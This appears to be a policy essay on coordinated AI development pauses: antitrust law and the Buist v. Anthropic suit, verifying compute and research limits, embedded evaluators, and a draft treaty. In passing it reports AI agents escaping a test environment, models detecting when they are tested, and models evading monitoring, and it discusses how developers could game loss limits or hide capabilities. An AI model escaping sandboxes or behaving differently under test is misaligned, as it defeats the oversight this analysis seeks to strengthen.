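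A pause might be illegal even under the rule of reason. In National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978), an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to bad engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided that competition gives better results, and the engineers could not challenge that decision in court.

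Advocates of a joint pause argue, much as the engineers did, that competition itself is dangerous. A judge who follows *Professional Engineers* would have to disregard this argument, even if an economist found it convincing and the developers were sincere.

Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient toward a monitored pause triggered by a failed test, because the harm could be catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought anything from an AI company. That is possible, but a collapsing bridge can also kill people who never hired the engineer, so the developers would have to persuade the court that the size of the danger makes a legal difference.

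### What makes a pause work also proves the agreement

Rivals can rely on a pause only if they know what they have promised each other, and a clear promise is what a plaintiff needs to prove. Felstead considers this the real difficulty. In the pausing agreement in the table, the contract itself is the agreement a plaintiff must prove. The notice of a failed test shows that the companies were in contact just before they all stopped. To check compliance, the companies have to reveal what they are training, which competitors normally keep secret. The penalty clause fines a company for working on its own product.

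Alaga and Schuett, who stress that they are not antitrust experts, suggest some precautions. Developers could each promise to pause without discussing it with the others. They could report a dangerous capability without mentioning any plan to pause, and an auditor could pass on the report. The precautions also include not retaliating against a company that declines to take part.

Under these precautions, a developer could not ask its rivals whether they would stop, so it would lose much of the reassurance that makes a pause worth joining. It could still deter rivals from resuming training, because resuming when a rival does is ordinary competition. It would run into legal danger if it promised a rival beforehand to stay stopped for as long as the rival did.

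The risk of antitrust lawsuits also lowers the payoff from a joint pause. In the earlier example with a catastrophe cost of 1,000, suppose the expected cost of lawsuits reduces each developer's payoff from a joint pause from 40 to 20. Each developer then needs to be 44% confident that the other will pause, up from 32%, before pausing is the better choice. If lawsuits reduce the payoff by more than 50, racing is better whatever the other developer does, and the assurance game becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

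Developers can incur much of the cost of an antitrust case without losing it, so the threat of a suit still discourages safety agreements even if some of them would survive in court. According to Felstead, a developer's lawyers must consider years of litigation, damages of three times the loss, further class actions, and state attorneys general who don't have to follow federal decisions about whom to prosecute.

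### Buist v. Anthropic

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in Northern California. The users are in Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country. Levine (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*, reports that they make a single claim under section 1 of the Sherman Act, that the four companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products.

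The plaintiffs allege an agreement that was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", whereas plaintiffs in cartel cases usually have to prove a secret deal. They treat Amodei's essay as the offer, citing his statement that coordination would let companies slow down "without sacrificing commercial advantage". They cite the replies from Musk, Altman and Hassabis as acceptance. Musk replied first, within about an hour. Two days later Altman added that AI progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be".

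The plaintiffs also allege, according to Levine, that a working group of company representatives had met privately and regularly since July. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed on 15 September that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Amodei had asked for an antitrust waiver and Altman had declined to wait for one, and the plaintiffs use both statements to argue that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead.

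They don't accuse the companies of faking their fears about safety. Under Professional Engineers they don't need to.

The claimed injury is unusual because no price went up. The plaintiffs argue that subscribers pay partly for a steady supply of better models, so slower improvement at the same monthly fee is a hidden overcharge. In a hypothetical case, if ten million people paid $20 a month and a jury found that the slowdown made a year of service worth 5% less, the loss would be $120 million. The companies would owe $360 million, because antitrust law triples damages. The plaintiffs also want an injunction to end the alleged agreement.

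One of the case's serious weaknesses is that the companies may not have agreed on anything definite. Altman committed OpenAI to the first of Amodei's three steps, access for outside evaluators, which Anthropic had promised to provide regardless of what other companies did. No executive named a speed or a date. The plaintiffs have no internal documents or confidential witnesses to prove a more definite agreement, though they could demand documents if a judge lets the case go ahead.

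The injury is also hard to show so soon. The plaintiffs concede that a slowdown agreed in September would not yet have affected the products on sale, but they argue that it has already changed how the companies invest and plan releases. That argument supports their request for an injunction, which can address future harm, more than their claim for damages. To calculate damages, they would have to estimate how good the models would have become without the alleged agreement.

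American courts need more than similar behaviour by rivals to infer an agreement, and they ask whether the behaviour would have made sense for a company acting alone. In July, executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the statement that each company faced "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. If all of them later slowed at once, a plaintiff could quote that line to argue that only an agreement explains it.

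By early October the plaintiffs had served all four companies, and none had responded. Levine gives OpenAI's deadline as 14 October and the other companies' as 15 October. No judge had certified a class, so the four subscribers represented only themselves. The first case conference is set for 23 December before Magistrate Judge Nathanael Cousins.

### Who wants an exemption

Amodei anticipated the problem in the essay, writing that it would help if the US government mediated discussions between developers "or at least" enabled them. Officials would not have to take part, but they would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) also quotes Altman's reply that OpenAI welcomed a federal framework but did not need to wait for "an anti-trust exemption or legislation"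 before starting work. The two positions conflict if Altman meant a joint limit on speed, but not if he meant safety work that each company can do by itself.

A waiver that only lets companies discuss a pause would not let them agree to a joint limit on speed. The companies have since approached Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. As the title indicates, the administration sees this as an attempt by leading companies to protect their position.

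Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for more safety regulation while seeking antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The two requests are compatible, since a company that fears AI could want both a law and permission to act before Congress passes one. But his suspicion matters because the FTC shares federal antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department. Trump has gone further and called efforts to limit AI part of a "conspiracy".

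The companies' critics have reason to be suspicious. Frontier training is very expensive, so an agreement to do less of it could save the developers money even if AI were harmless. If the agreement also set rules that only large companies could meet, it would keep out newcomers. Nick Rowley, the lead lawyer for the Buist plaintiffs, warned that AI could kill everyone if "private self-serving agreements" among profit-seeking companies controlled its safety. His clients object to the companies going ahead without an exemption, but not to their asking Congress or the White House for one, or for regulation.

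Most antitrust experts who answered a November poll opposed an exemption too. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked specialists of varied political views how the law should treat competitors who agree that safety requires slowing or coordinating the release of new capabilities. Most commonly, they opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from the agencies. One expert cited a long history of companies setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Another doubted that Congress could write a sensible exemption. At least one would accept either an exemption or guidance for any explicit coordination.

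The experts disagreed about whether existing law is adequate. Some thought the rule of reason could accommodate genuine safety cooperation. One objected that it is not regulators' role to accept less competition in exchange for greater safety, and that the decision in *Professional Engineers* may forbid it. The rule of reason may work well for sharing test results or agreeing on a common safety test, which need not restrict anyone's output. But the objection is hard to answer for a pause, because the whole purpose of a pause is to restrict output.

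### Lawful ways to slow down

Companies take the least legal risk when they decide separately. Any developer may stop training for its own reasons, and OpenAI did so twice in 2026. Fortune reported the second halt in late September, after OpenAI's agents again escaped a test environment. Developers could also publish their test results before release, so that outside researchers can object and the public can press for a pause. But separate decisions give rivals no assurance, and a company's public statement that it would act if others did can look like an offer, as Amodei has found.

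A standards body or shared auditor gives more assurance, and each developer could sign a contract with it instead of with its rivals. Alaga and Schuett suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, could require its members to commit to pausing. They expect these individual contracts to avoid antitrust trouble. Felstead finds a shared auditor more defensible than a direct agreement but still risky, because one company's failed test would stop another company's work. His caution seems right, since courts have found conspiracies where rivals each made a deal with the same middleman, knowing that the others were doing so too.

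A standards body would face less antitrust risk if it only set a test that every model should pass before release. A developer whose model passed could go as fast as it liked. The standard might still slow the industry, because passing would take time and money, but no developer would have to stop because a rival's model had failed. The standard also wouldn't restrict research inside the companies.

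The antitrust agencies could make some of these agreements less risky. A company can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a planned arrangement, or ask the FTC for an advisory opinion. The agencies have also opened an inquiry into new guidance on collaboration between competitors, and several commenters asked them to protect cooperation on AI safety. Felstead wants the guidance to explain when a pause would fall under the rule of reason.

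Letters and guidance do not bind private plaintiffs or the states. The Buist plaintiffs could have sued even if the Justice Department had approved Amodei's essay in full. A waiver would not bind these parties either, unless Congress wrote it into law.

Congress could close the gap in two ways. It could exempt agreements to pause from the antitrust laws, which would leave the companies to decide when and how to stop, or it could order developers to stop when a model crosses a dangerous threshold. Felstead calls the second option the cleanest solution, because companies that obey a legal order are not conspiring. One of the Chamber's experts also preferred regulation in advance, arguing that the major developers have shown they do not act on the public's interest in safety.

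A statutory pause also has the advantage that elected officials set the terms, but it has drawbacks that a private agreement would avoid. Legislation takes time, companies may lobby for weak rules, and the regulator may be reluctant to enforce them. Legislators would also have to define "frontier model" and "dangerous capability" precisely enough for the definitions to remain usable through several generations of technology. Felstead saw no sign in June that such a law was coming, and an American statute would not make Chinese developers stop.

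### The White House Accord

The government has so far chosen to convene the companies. Its voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence dates from 29 September 2026, eleven days after the subscribers filed Buist. The accord concerns AI in general, as the administration now uses "Super Intelligence" for all AI, the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026).

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

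None of these steps limits how fast companies develop AI. A company could meet both deadlines and still train its next model as fast as its chips allowed. The new teams and auditors might slow a release if they found something alarming and the company listened to them, but the announced steps don't require the company or its rivals to stop after a bad finding. The accord provides people who could carry out the first step of the coordinated pausing scheme, but it leaves out the third.

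That omission is also why the accord carries little antitrust risk. Competitors that each hire an auditor have not restricted anyone's output. If the companies added a joint speed limit, the President's support would not necessarily protect them. In United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had knowingly gone along with their scheme to prop up petrol prices. The Supreme Court held that the officials' tacit approval gave the companies no immunity, because Congress had not authorised the scheme.

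## Checking that others have stopped

Even under a lawful agreement to pause, each party would wonder whether the others were keeping it. Inspection could give parties that don't trust each other the confidence an assurance game requires, but how much confidence depends on what the agreement forbids. Inspectors with access to a data centre could count its chips today. To prove what the chips are computing, they would need equipment that engineers have not yet built or tested against a determined cheat. If the agreement also forbids research, inspectors would have no known way to reliably find a small team trying out ideas on a few chips.

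### What an inspector must establish

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, surveyed the methods, drawing on 18 expert interviews. They consider only computing that occupies thousands of AI chips for several months, and they divide the inspector's job into four questions:

1. Did the declared computing work really produce the models and outputs that the operator says it did?
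2. Do those models, and the data and code behind them, have the properties that the agreement requires?
3. Does the declared work account for everything the known data centres did?
4. Does anyone have a hidden data centre, or scattered chips that add up to one?

Inspectors could answer the third question with compute accounting, which checks how a data centre's chips spent their time. A centre with 50,000 chips has 4.5 million chip-days available over 90 days. If each chip does about 3.5 × 10^19 useful operations a day, roughly what an Nvidia H100 does at 40% of its top speed, a training run at the limit of 10^26 operations would take about 2.9 million chip-days. If inspectors confirm that 4.2 million chip-days went on serving customers, the remaining 300,000 allow only about 10^25 operations, a tenth of the limit. The centre can't have broken the limit alone, but ten such centres working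 together could have, because their remaining chip-days add up to 3 million.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) worry about distributed training, which lets separate data centres work on one model. As the technique improves, a state could cheat by spreading a forbidden training run across many modest sites, and inspectors might then have to watch even fairly small ones.

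### The methods and how ready they are

Baker and colleagues call six of the methods below "layers", meaning largely independent sources of assurance: the three that monitor chips in use, plus whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. They treat satellite images only as a supplement.

| Method | What it shows | Readiness | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register and physical count | Where the declared chips are | Usable now, given access | Chips that nobody declared |
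| Location signals from chips | Roughly where each equipped chip is | Needs new or added hardware with better security | Older chips without the hardware |
| Security features inside chips | What each chip ran | Some features are common, but their use for inspection poses unsolved problems | Work on chips that lack the features |
| Network taps between chips | Whether the traffic matches the declared work | Needs development | Sites without taps |
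| Power meters and other sensors | Whether the declared jobs add up to the total work done | Needs development | Jobs that someone has designed to mislead the check |
| Whistleblowers | Any violation that staff know about | Usable now | Projects with few and loyal staff |
| Interviews | Contradictions between accounts | Usable now | People who lie well |
| National intelligence | Hidden projects, purchases and hiring | In use for other weapons | Small projects, and its evidence is hard for third parties to check |
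| Satellite images | Large buildings and construction | In use | Small sites, and what any chip is computing |

Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the factory instead of searching the world for secret buildings. Only a few companies make advanced AI chips, so a register could begin with their output. Inspectors would also visit each declared data centre, count its chips and install cameras to check that none left. The register would still lack chips smuggled or hidden before the count. It would be easier to run if few countries held many chips, since fewer governments would have to take part.

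A chip could also report its location. Servers around the world would send it a signal and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so each delay sets a maximum distance between the chip and that server. The chip would sign its replies with a secret key, which would have to be protected because anyone who extracted it could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

Finding out what the chips are doing is harder. Security features inside a chip could record its work, which would give inspectors their most detailed view. But both the inspected and inspecting countries would have to trust the chip's supplier, and operators might have to replace chips that are not secure enough.

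Network taps avoid some of this, because engineers could add them to chips already in service. They would read the data that chips send each other and check it against the declared work. A related design puts a secure processor beside each AI chip to save snapshots of the chip's memory or control which other chips it communicates with. The casing destroys the chip if it detects tampering. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that one version of this design would take less than two years to develop and test. In July 2025, Baker and colleagues still listed both the taps and the software for analysing their data as open problems.

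Power meters and similar sensors give cruder information. Inspectors could estimate a data centre's total computing from its power use, then check whether the declared jobs add up to that total. They would test the declarations by re-running samples of the work on a separate cluster that both sides trusted. No such cluster exists yet, and Scher and Thiergart call it "a tall order". They also doubt that power readings alone would reveal what kind of work a chip was doing if a capable state were disguising it.

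One of their favoured ideas is to limit how fast groups of chips can exchange data with the outside, which requires no access to anybody's code. Chips training a model together must constantly exchange large volumes of data about how to adjust its weights, whereas answering a customer's question sends only a little text in and out. Inspectors could therefore let 128 chips communicate quickly among themselves but give them only a very slow connection to the outside. The group could still serve customers but would be of little use in a large training run. This probably needs only minor changes to existing technology, though inspectors would need physical access to install the limits and check that they stayed in place.

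The personnel methods need much less new technology. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement could copy this and add asylum for informants and their families. Interviews also have a precedent in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives inspectors the right to question facility staff.

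Combining methods helps if they are independent. If each of the six layers had a 30% chance of catching a violation, together they would catch it 88% of the time. But if a secret site used chips without any monitoring equipment, only the three personnel layers would apply, and the chance would drop to 66%.

Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every technical obstacle they identified, but they expect that cheats could get around the chip and sensor layers until there is much more research. Scher and Thiergart think the vast majority of their methods need years of work, but they are hopeful because inspectors with more physical access can often do without the missing technology. An early agreement is therefore feasible only between governments willing to let foreign inspectors into their data centres.

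### Why a compute limit weakens

A limit on the number of operations in a training run becomes less effective each year, even if everybody obeys it, because researchers keep finding algorithms that reach the same capability with fewer operations. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts many AI tests on a single scale to compare models over long periods, and estimates that the number of operations needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about six each year.

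At that rate, a training run at the fixed limit of 10^26 operations would achieve as much after one year of progress as 6 × 10^26 operations would have at the start, and after two years as much as 3.6 × 10^27. A model that needed the full 10^26 at the start would need only about 2.8 × 10^24 two years later. That is about 80,000 chip-days in the data centre described above, so the 300,000 that inspectors could not explain would be enough to train the model three times. Inspectors could therefore no longer rule out a model of that capability with the accounting that was enough to rule out a violation at the start.

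Regulators could cut the limit sixfold every year to keep up. After two years they would be looking for runs that about 900 chips could finish in 90 days, which is below the scale that Baker and colleagues designed their layers for. They would also have to inspect many more businesses and universities with no interest in frontier AI.

The limit may already be too high. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed on 4 December that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Public estimates had typically overstated their training compute. A 10^26 limit in force since January would therefore have allowed Anthropic to release most of its models that year.

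The disclosure undermines agreements whose drafters expected to have more time. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, pointed to Plan A, a proposal to make new algorithms public on the theory that inspectors would be monitoring every cluster large enough to use them. If frontier models need less compute than the planners assumed, unmonitored clusters become dangerous sooner. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" is compatible with Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more. On that reading, a limit could still prevent the most dangerous capabilities for a while.

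Counting chips can still help. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A cap on a developer's total research compute would also cover its small experiments, which a cap on the largest run would miss.

### Limiting the result instead

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November to base limits on what training achieves. In pretraining, the first stage, a model learns to predict text, and its "loss" measures how badly it predicts. Developers would each promise not to train a model below a certain loss until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached an agreed milestone. A better algorithm would only bring a developer to this limit sooner, whereas it would let the developer achieve more under a limit on compute.

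Unfortunately, developers can make a model much more capable without improving its loss by using reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, which rewards the model for solving problems. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that the Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet models had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than o3 but scored lower, at 137 against 149. The index scores come from different test settings, so small gaps mean little, but a limit on loss alone could push developers towards more reinforcement learning.

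*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) adds that companies could game the measure. For example, a capable model that never used the letter Z would have infinite loss on ordinary text. Auditors would spot that trick easily, but they would have to read the training code and data to catch subtler ones. They might also have to train the model a little further to bring out abilities its developer had hidden.

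Algorithmic progress would also accumulate unused while the limit held. A company that broke the limit could then catch up very quickly, and so could a rival that stole the methods. Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal if a reasonable third party adjudicates it, and would like it much more if it also restricted work on pretraining algorithms. Kaplan prefers to combine several measures, including how capable the finished model is, how well it can evade monitoring and how much of the research AI does. Inspectors would need access to the company to measure any of these, because they couldn't do so from outside a data centre.

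### Research is harder to check than chips

If new algorithms erode a compute limit, a lasting halt has to restrict the research that produces them. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) examines how governments could check compliance with such a ban, using an earlier draft treaty as the framework. He lists 28 mechanisms, from search warrants to sting operations, but leaves open exactly which research the treaty would forbid.

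Research leaves fewer traces than training does. Scher cites an analysis which found that researchers had developed about half the innovations behind two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less than the equivalent of eight H100 chips, or around 10^21 operations. That is a hundred-thousandth of a 10^26-operation limit. A cluster of that size costs more than an ordinary consumer would spend, but Scher knows of no method that could find every such cluster.

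A secret project would still face obstacles. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need a bigger and more visible cluster. Probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance frontier AI, few enough for governments to know who most of them are. Scher also expects a criminal ban would scare off investors and most researchers, reducing total effort to perhaps 1–10% of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative.

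One of his more promising mechanisms relies on the need for large clusters. Suppose a hidden team discovers a better training method on a few chips. To get the full benefit, the team would want to use a large data centre, where inspectors review the code of every big training run. If the code contains a method that was unknown before the ban, somebody has been doing forbidden research. The check can't catch a team that keeps both its research and its training on hidden chips, but such a team couldn't use the largest clusters.

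Resident inspectors could follow the work at declared companies day to day, as US regulators have done at nuclear power plants since 1978. An AI system could screen all code and experiment logs, provided that inspectors could prove it had received all of them and that nobody had tricked it. Inspectors could also test models at intervals. If a treaty had frozen both compute and research, a sudden improvement would suggest cheating. But models increasingly detect when they are being tested, so Scher would treat a surprising score only as a reason to investigate.

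Automation makes a secret project much harder to detect. Once AI systems can do the research themselves, a government may need only a few trusted people and some chips. If each member has an independent 1% chance of reporting the project, the chance of at least one whistleblower is 87% with 200 staff but only 18% with 20.

Scher therefore considers secret data centres the hardest problem, especially if an agreement comes after AI has become good at AI research. Ordinary use of an existing model could then count as a violation, since the model could be designing its successor, and inspectors would have to know what nearly every relevant cluster was being used for. It helps that people object less to intrusive monitoring of AI systems than of human researchers. Scher is uncertain how easy a research ban would be to verify. The case for an early agreement seems stronger than the case for an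 early ban on large training runs alone, because whistleblowers and intelligence agencies work best while secret research still needs many people.

### Inspection against secrecy

An inspector who can see enough to confirm a pause may also see things worth stealing, such as a model's weights, training data and code. Military uses make this worse, because a government that plans operations or analyses intelligence on the same kind of chips used to train AI can't hand records of that work to its main rival. But if the agreement exempts military data centres, they become the obvious place to continue forbidden work.

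Most proposed remedies let inspectors check a claim without seeing the information behind it. A chip can run a program in a sealed section of its hardware that accepts only code both sides have approved and hides each side's data from the other. Inspectors could use this to test a model without obtaining its weights, or to confirm that a training run was under the limit without learning what it was for. Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not withstand an attack by a well-resourced state. Scher's automated code reviewer could likewise report a suspected violation without showing the code to a human inspector.

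Inspectors can also collect less information in the first place. A location signal can reveal only a chip's approximate location, and a limit on connection speed works without anyone knowing what the chip is computing. Baker and colleagues would inspect only very large amounts of compute so that small companies and universities keep their privacy. But as efficiency improves, inspectors need to monitor ever smaller clusters, which conflicts with that protection.

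Governments would also have reason to distrust the monitoring equipment itself. A network tap with a hidden flaw would be very useful for spying, so both governments would have to examine its design and limit what it could send out. Baker and colleagues suggest that if a monitoring feature could also disable chips, several parties should have to approve its use, so that no single country could shut down another's data centres.

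Other safeguards are procedural. An official from a researcher's own country could supervise the interview, and an international judge whom the host country had accepted could approve searches. The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further by allowing inspections at short notice anywhere in a member state, with no right of refusal. No member has ever requested one, so the treaty shows that governments will accept such inspections in principle but not how they would behave when inspectors arrived. Scher also warns that a government could use these powers for political repression, with a ban on AI research as the pretext.

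Companies have a commercial version of the same problem. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Pachocki admitting that publishing OpenAI's losses would show competitors more clearly where the company stood. Pachocki decided that shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify doing so. A company could instead show the sensitive material to a few outsiders and let them report their findings.

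### Embedded evaluators

Using evaluators of this kind is the first of Amodei's three steps. He calls them the key to verifying any promise to slow down, and compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that the evaluators can watch models develop during training, follow decisions about how the company builds and releases them, and talk directly to employees. Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years.

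Outside testers used to receive a model only shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing at that stage could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Testing a finished model also reveals little about the company's controls, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of a model it runs internally. Timing matters even more for a pause, because a company that secretly continued training might not release anything to test.

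EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that in October, Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, stressed that the company could not veto METR's conclusions. But it can remove sensitive details from the published reports. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), some information is kept private because it could help malicious actors or because, like details of compute and training, it is commercially sensitive.

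METR had already disagreed with Anthropic in public. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's argument that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research, and concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support the claim. METR had seen some private material but did not yet have staff inside the company.

The deeper access has produced more evidence, though outsiders can see little of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR described the missing evidence as far as it could, and Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that might speed up other developers. A rival deciding whether to join a pause would therefore have to rely on METR's judgement. That is better than relying on Anthropic's word, but the rival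 still couldn't check the evidence itself.

Evaluators with full access can also draw conclusions that others dispute. METR estimated that AI caused 80% of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts the share below half. He argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will also give them more chips for experiments, and that those chips account for some of the acceleration. In the formula he uses, quadrupling the effective amount of labour alone speeds up progress by a factor of about 2.1, while quadrupling research compute as well speeds it up by a factor of 4. METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

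Inspectors checking a pacing agreement might not need to settle that argument. Checking how a company divides its compute would be simpler. This is one of three measures in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, along with how much of the research AI performs and how well people oversee its actions. Under the AI Futures Project's proposal to leave only 5% of compute for making models more capable, evaluators inside each company could compare its internal records with that figure. They would still have to judge which experiments counted as safety research.

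Their independence is a weak point. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. He says METR has too few staff, and by its own account some of them have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. It also worked from a shared research centre that hosts staff of AI developers. An accountant with comparable ties might have to give up an audit. Above all, Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it, whereas a bank can't dismiss its government supervisor.

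The objection about authority seems right, and it would matter more during a pause, because a company about to break the pause would have a strong reason to remove its evaluators. Their sudden removal would at least warn other companies. Anthropic admits that there are no standards yet for what evaluators may see or how they should report it, and that nobody has settled who should pay them. Amodei has since proposed that legislation include embedded evaluators, which could prevent a company from removing them.

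Even a legal right of access to every American developer would leave the international problem largely unsolved. Evaluators at Anthropic can examine a training run in the company's own systems, but not one at a Chinese company or a secret government site. Chinese officials might not accept the word of an American nonprofit that had agreed to keep its best evidence private. If China admitted evaluators to its leading developers, it could still move a forbidden project to an undeclared laboratory. Other governments would have to rely on missing chips, an informant or their own spies to find it.

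## Treaty terms, enforcement and how long a pause could hold

If a spy or an informant finds a forbidden AI project in another country, somebody has to stop it. The United States and China could probably stop a small country if they acted together, but no higher authority can make either of them obey. If one cheats, the other's most realistic response is to start racing again, so a pause between them depends on whether each could restart in time. In Gan's model, the time available to restart shrinks as the pause goes on.

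### What the most detailed draft would ban

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a complete treaty in fifteen articles, with a commentary on each. The treaty, written by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is meant to prevent superintelligence until people know how to build it safely, which could take decades. The researchers treat their numbers as best guesses for negotiators to revise.

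The United States and China would run the treaty through a two-member Executive Council, which could admit other powers later and would act only when all its members agreed. Under the council, a technical body would track chips, oversee training runs and keep a list of permitted training methods. Its director could tighten a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

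| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training run above 10^24 operations | Forbidden |
| Further training of a model older than the treaty, above 10^23 operations | Forbidden |
| Training run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations | Needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, and may use only listed methods |
| Training run below 10^22 operations | Free |
| Cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s | Only in a declared, monitored facility |
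| Running existing models | Allowed if inspectors can confirm that the chips are doing nothing forbidden |

Somebody who stays under the chip limit can't practically break the ban on large training runs. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, take about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24. Owners of bigger clusters would have 120 days to declare them and, if necessary, move them. They would still own the clusters and could keep serving customers.

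The limit of 10^24 operations was strict when Scher and colleagues chose it. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the frontier in August 2025, took about three times as many operations to train. They wanted to leave room for algorithms to improve, but most of that room is gone. At the threefold yearly improvement they assume, a training run at the limit would now produce a model at least as capable as DeepSeek-V3, and Ho and colleagues estimate a sixfold yearly improvement. The technical body could lower the limit, but it might then have to lower the chip limit too, and Scher and colleagues already expect clusters of fewer than 100 chips to be hard to find.

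That is why the draft also bans research. Members would have to stop work on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training across scattered sites, and on better AI chips and ways of making them. Nobody could fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or self-driving cars, could continue.

Each government would punish its own researchers, which could be difficult in the United States. The closest American precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes some information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, creates it. Courts have not settled whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government sued the magazine *The Progressive* to stop it from revealing how a hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

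### Enforcing the treaty against a great power

The draft sets out increasingly harsh responses to a suspected violation, but most of them work badly when the suspect is one of the two countries that run the treaty.

| Response | Who decides | If the suspect is the United States or China |
|---|---|---|
| Formal question | Any member | The suspect must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain within 5 days |
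| Inspection of a suspected site | Executive Council, by consensus | The suspect can vote against it |
| Extra monitoring or surrender of chips | Executive Council, by consensus | The suspect can vote against it |
| Trade sanctions, asset freezes and visa bans | Each government | Possible, but expensive for both sides |
| Appeal to the UN Security Council | Security Council | Both countries have a veto |
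| Sabotage, seizure of chips or a military strike | Any member with credible evidence | The suspect has nuclear weapons |

The two governments probably wouldn't sign without the consensus rule, but it also lets either refuse an inspection of its own territory, which members of the Chemical Weapons Convention cannot do. Inspectors would still have continuous access to declared data centres, where they could order chips switched off if they couldn't tell what the chips were doing. Secret sites would be harder to police, and the power to refuse an inspection matters most when a government is suspected of hiding one.

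The draft calls the harshest responses Protective Actions and allows them only as a last resort. A government that takes one must explain publicly what it is attacking and what would make it stop, and the other members promise not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues include force openly because they think a clear threat deters better than a vague one. They point to the 1998 bombing of Iraq, the Stuxnet computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges in 2010, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025.

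None of those targets had nuclear weapons. It is hard to believe that China or the United States would honour a promise not to retaliate if the other struck one of its data centres. The safeguard against abuse is also weak. The council reviews every attack afterwards, again by consensus, so a council member that attacked on a pretext could block a finding against itself.

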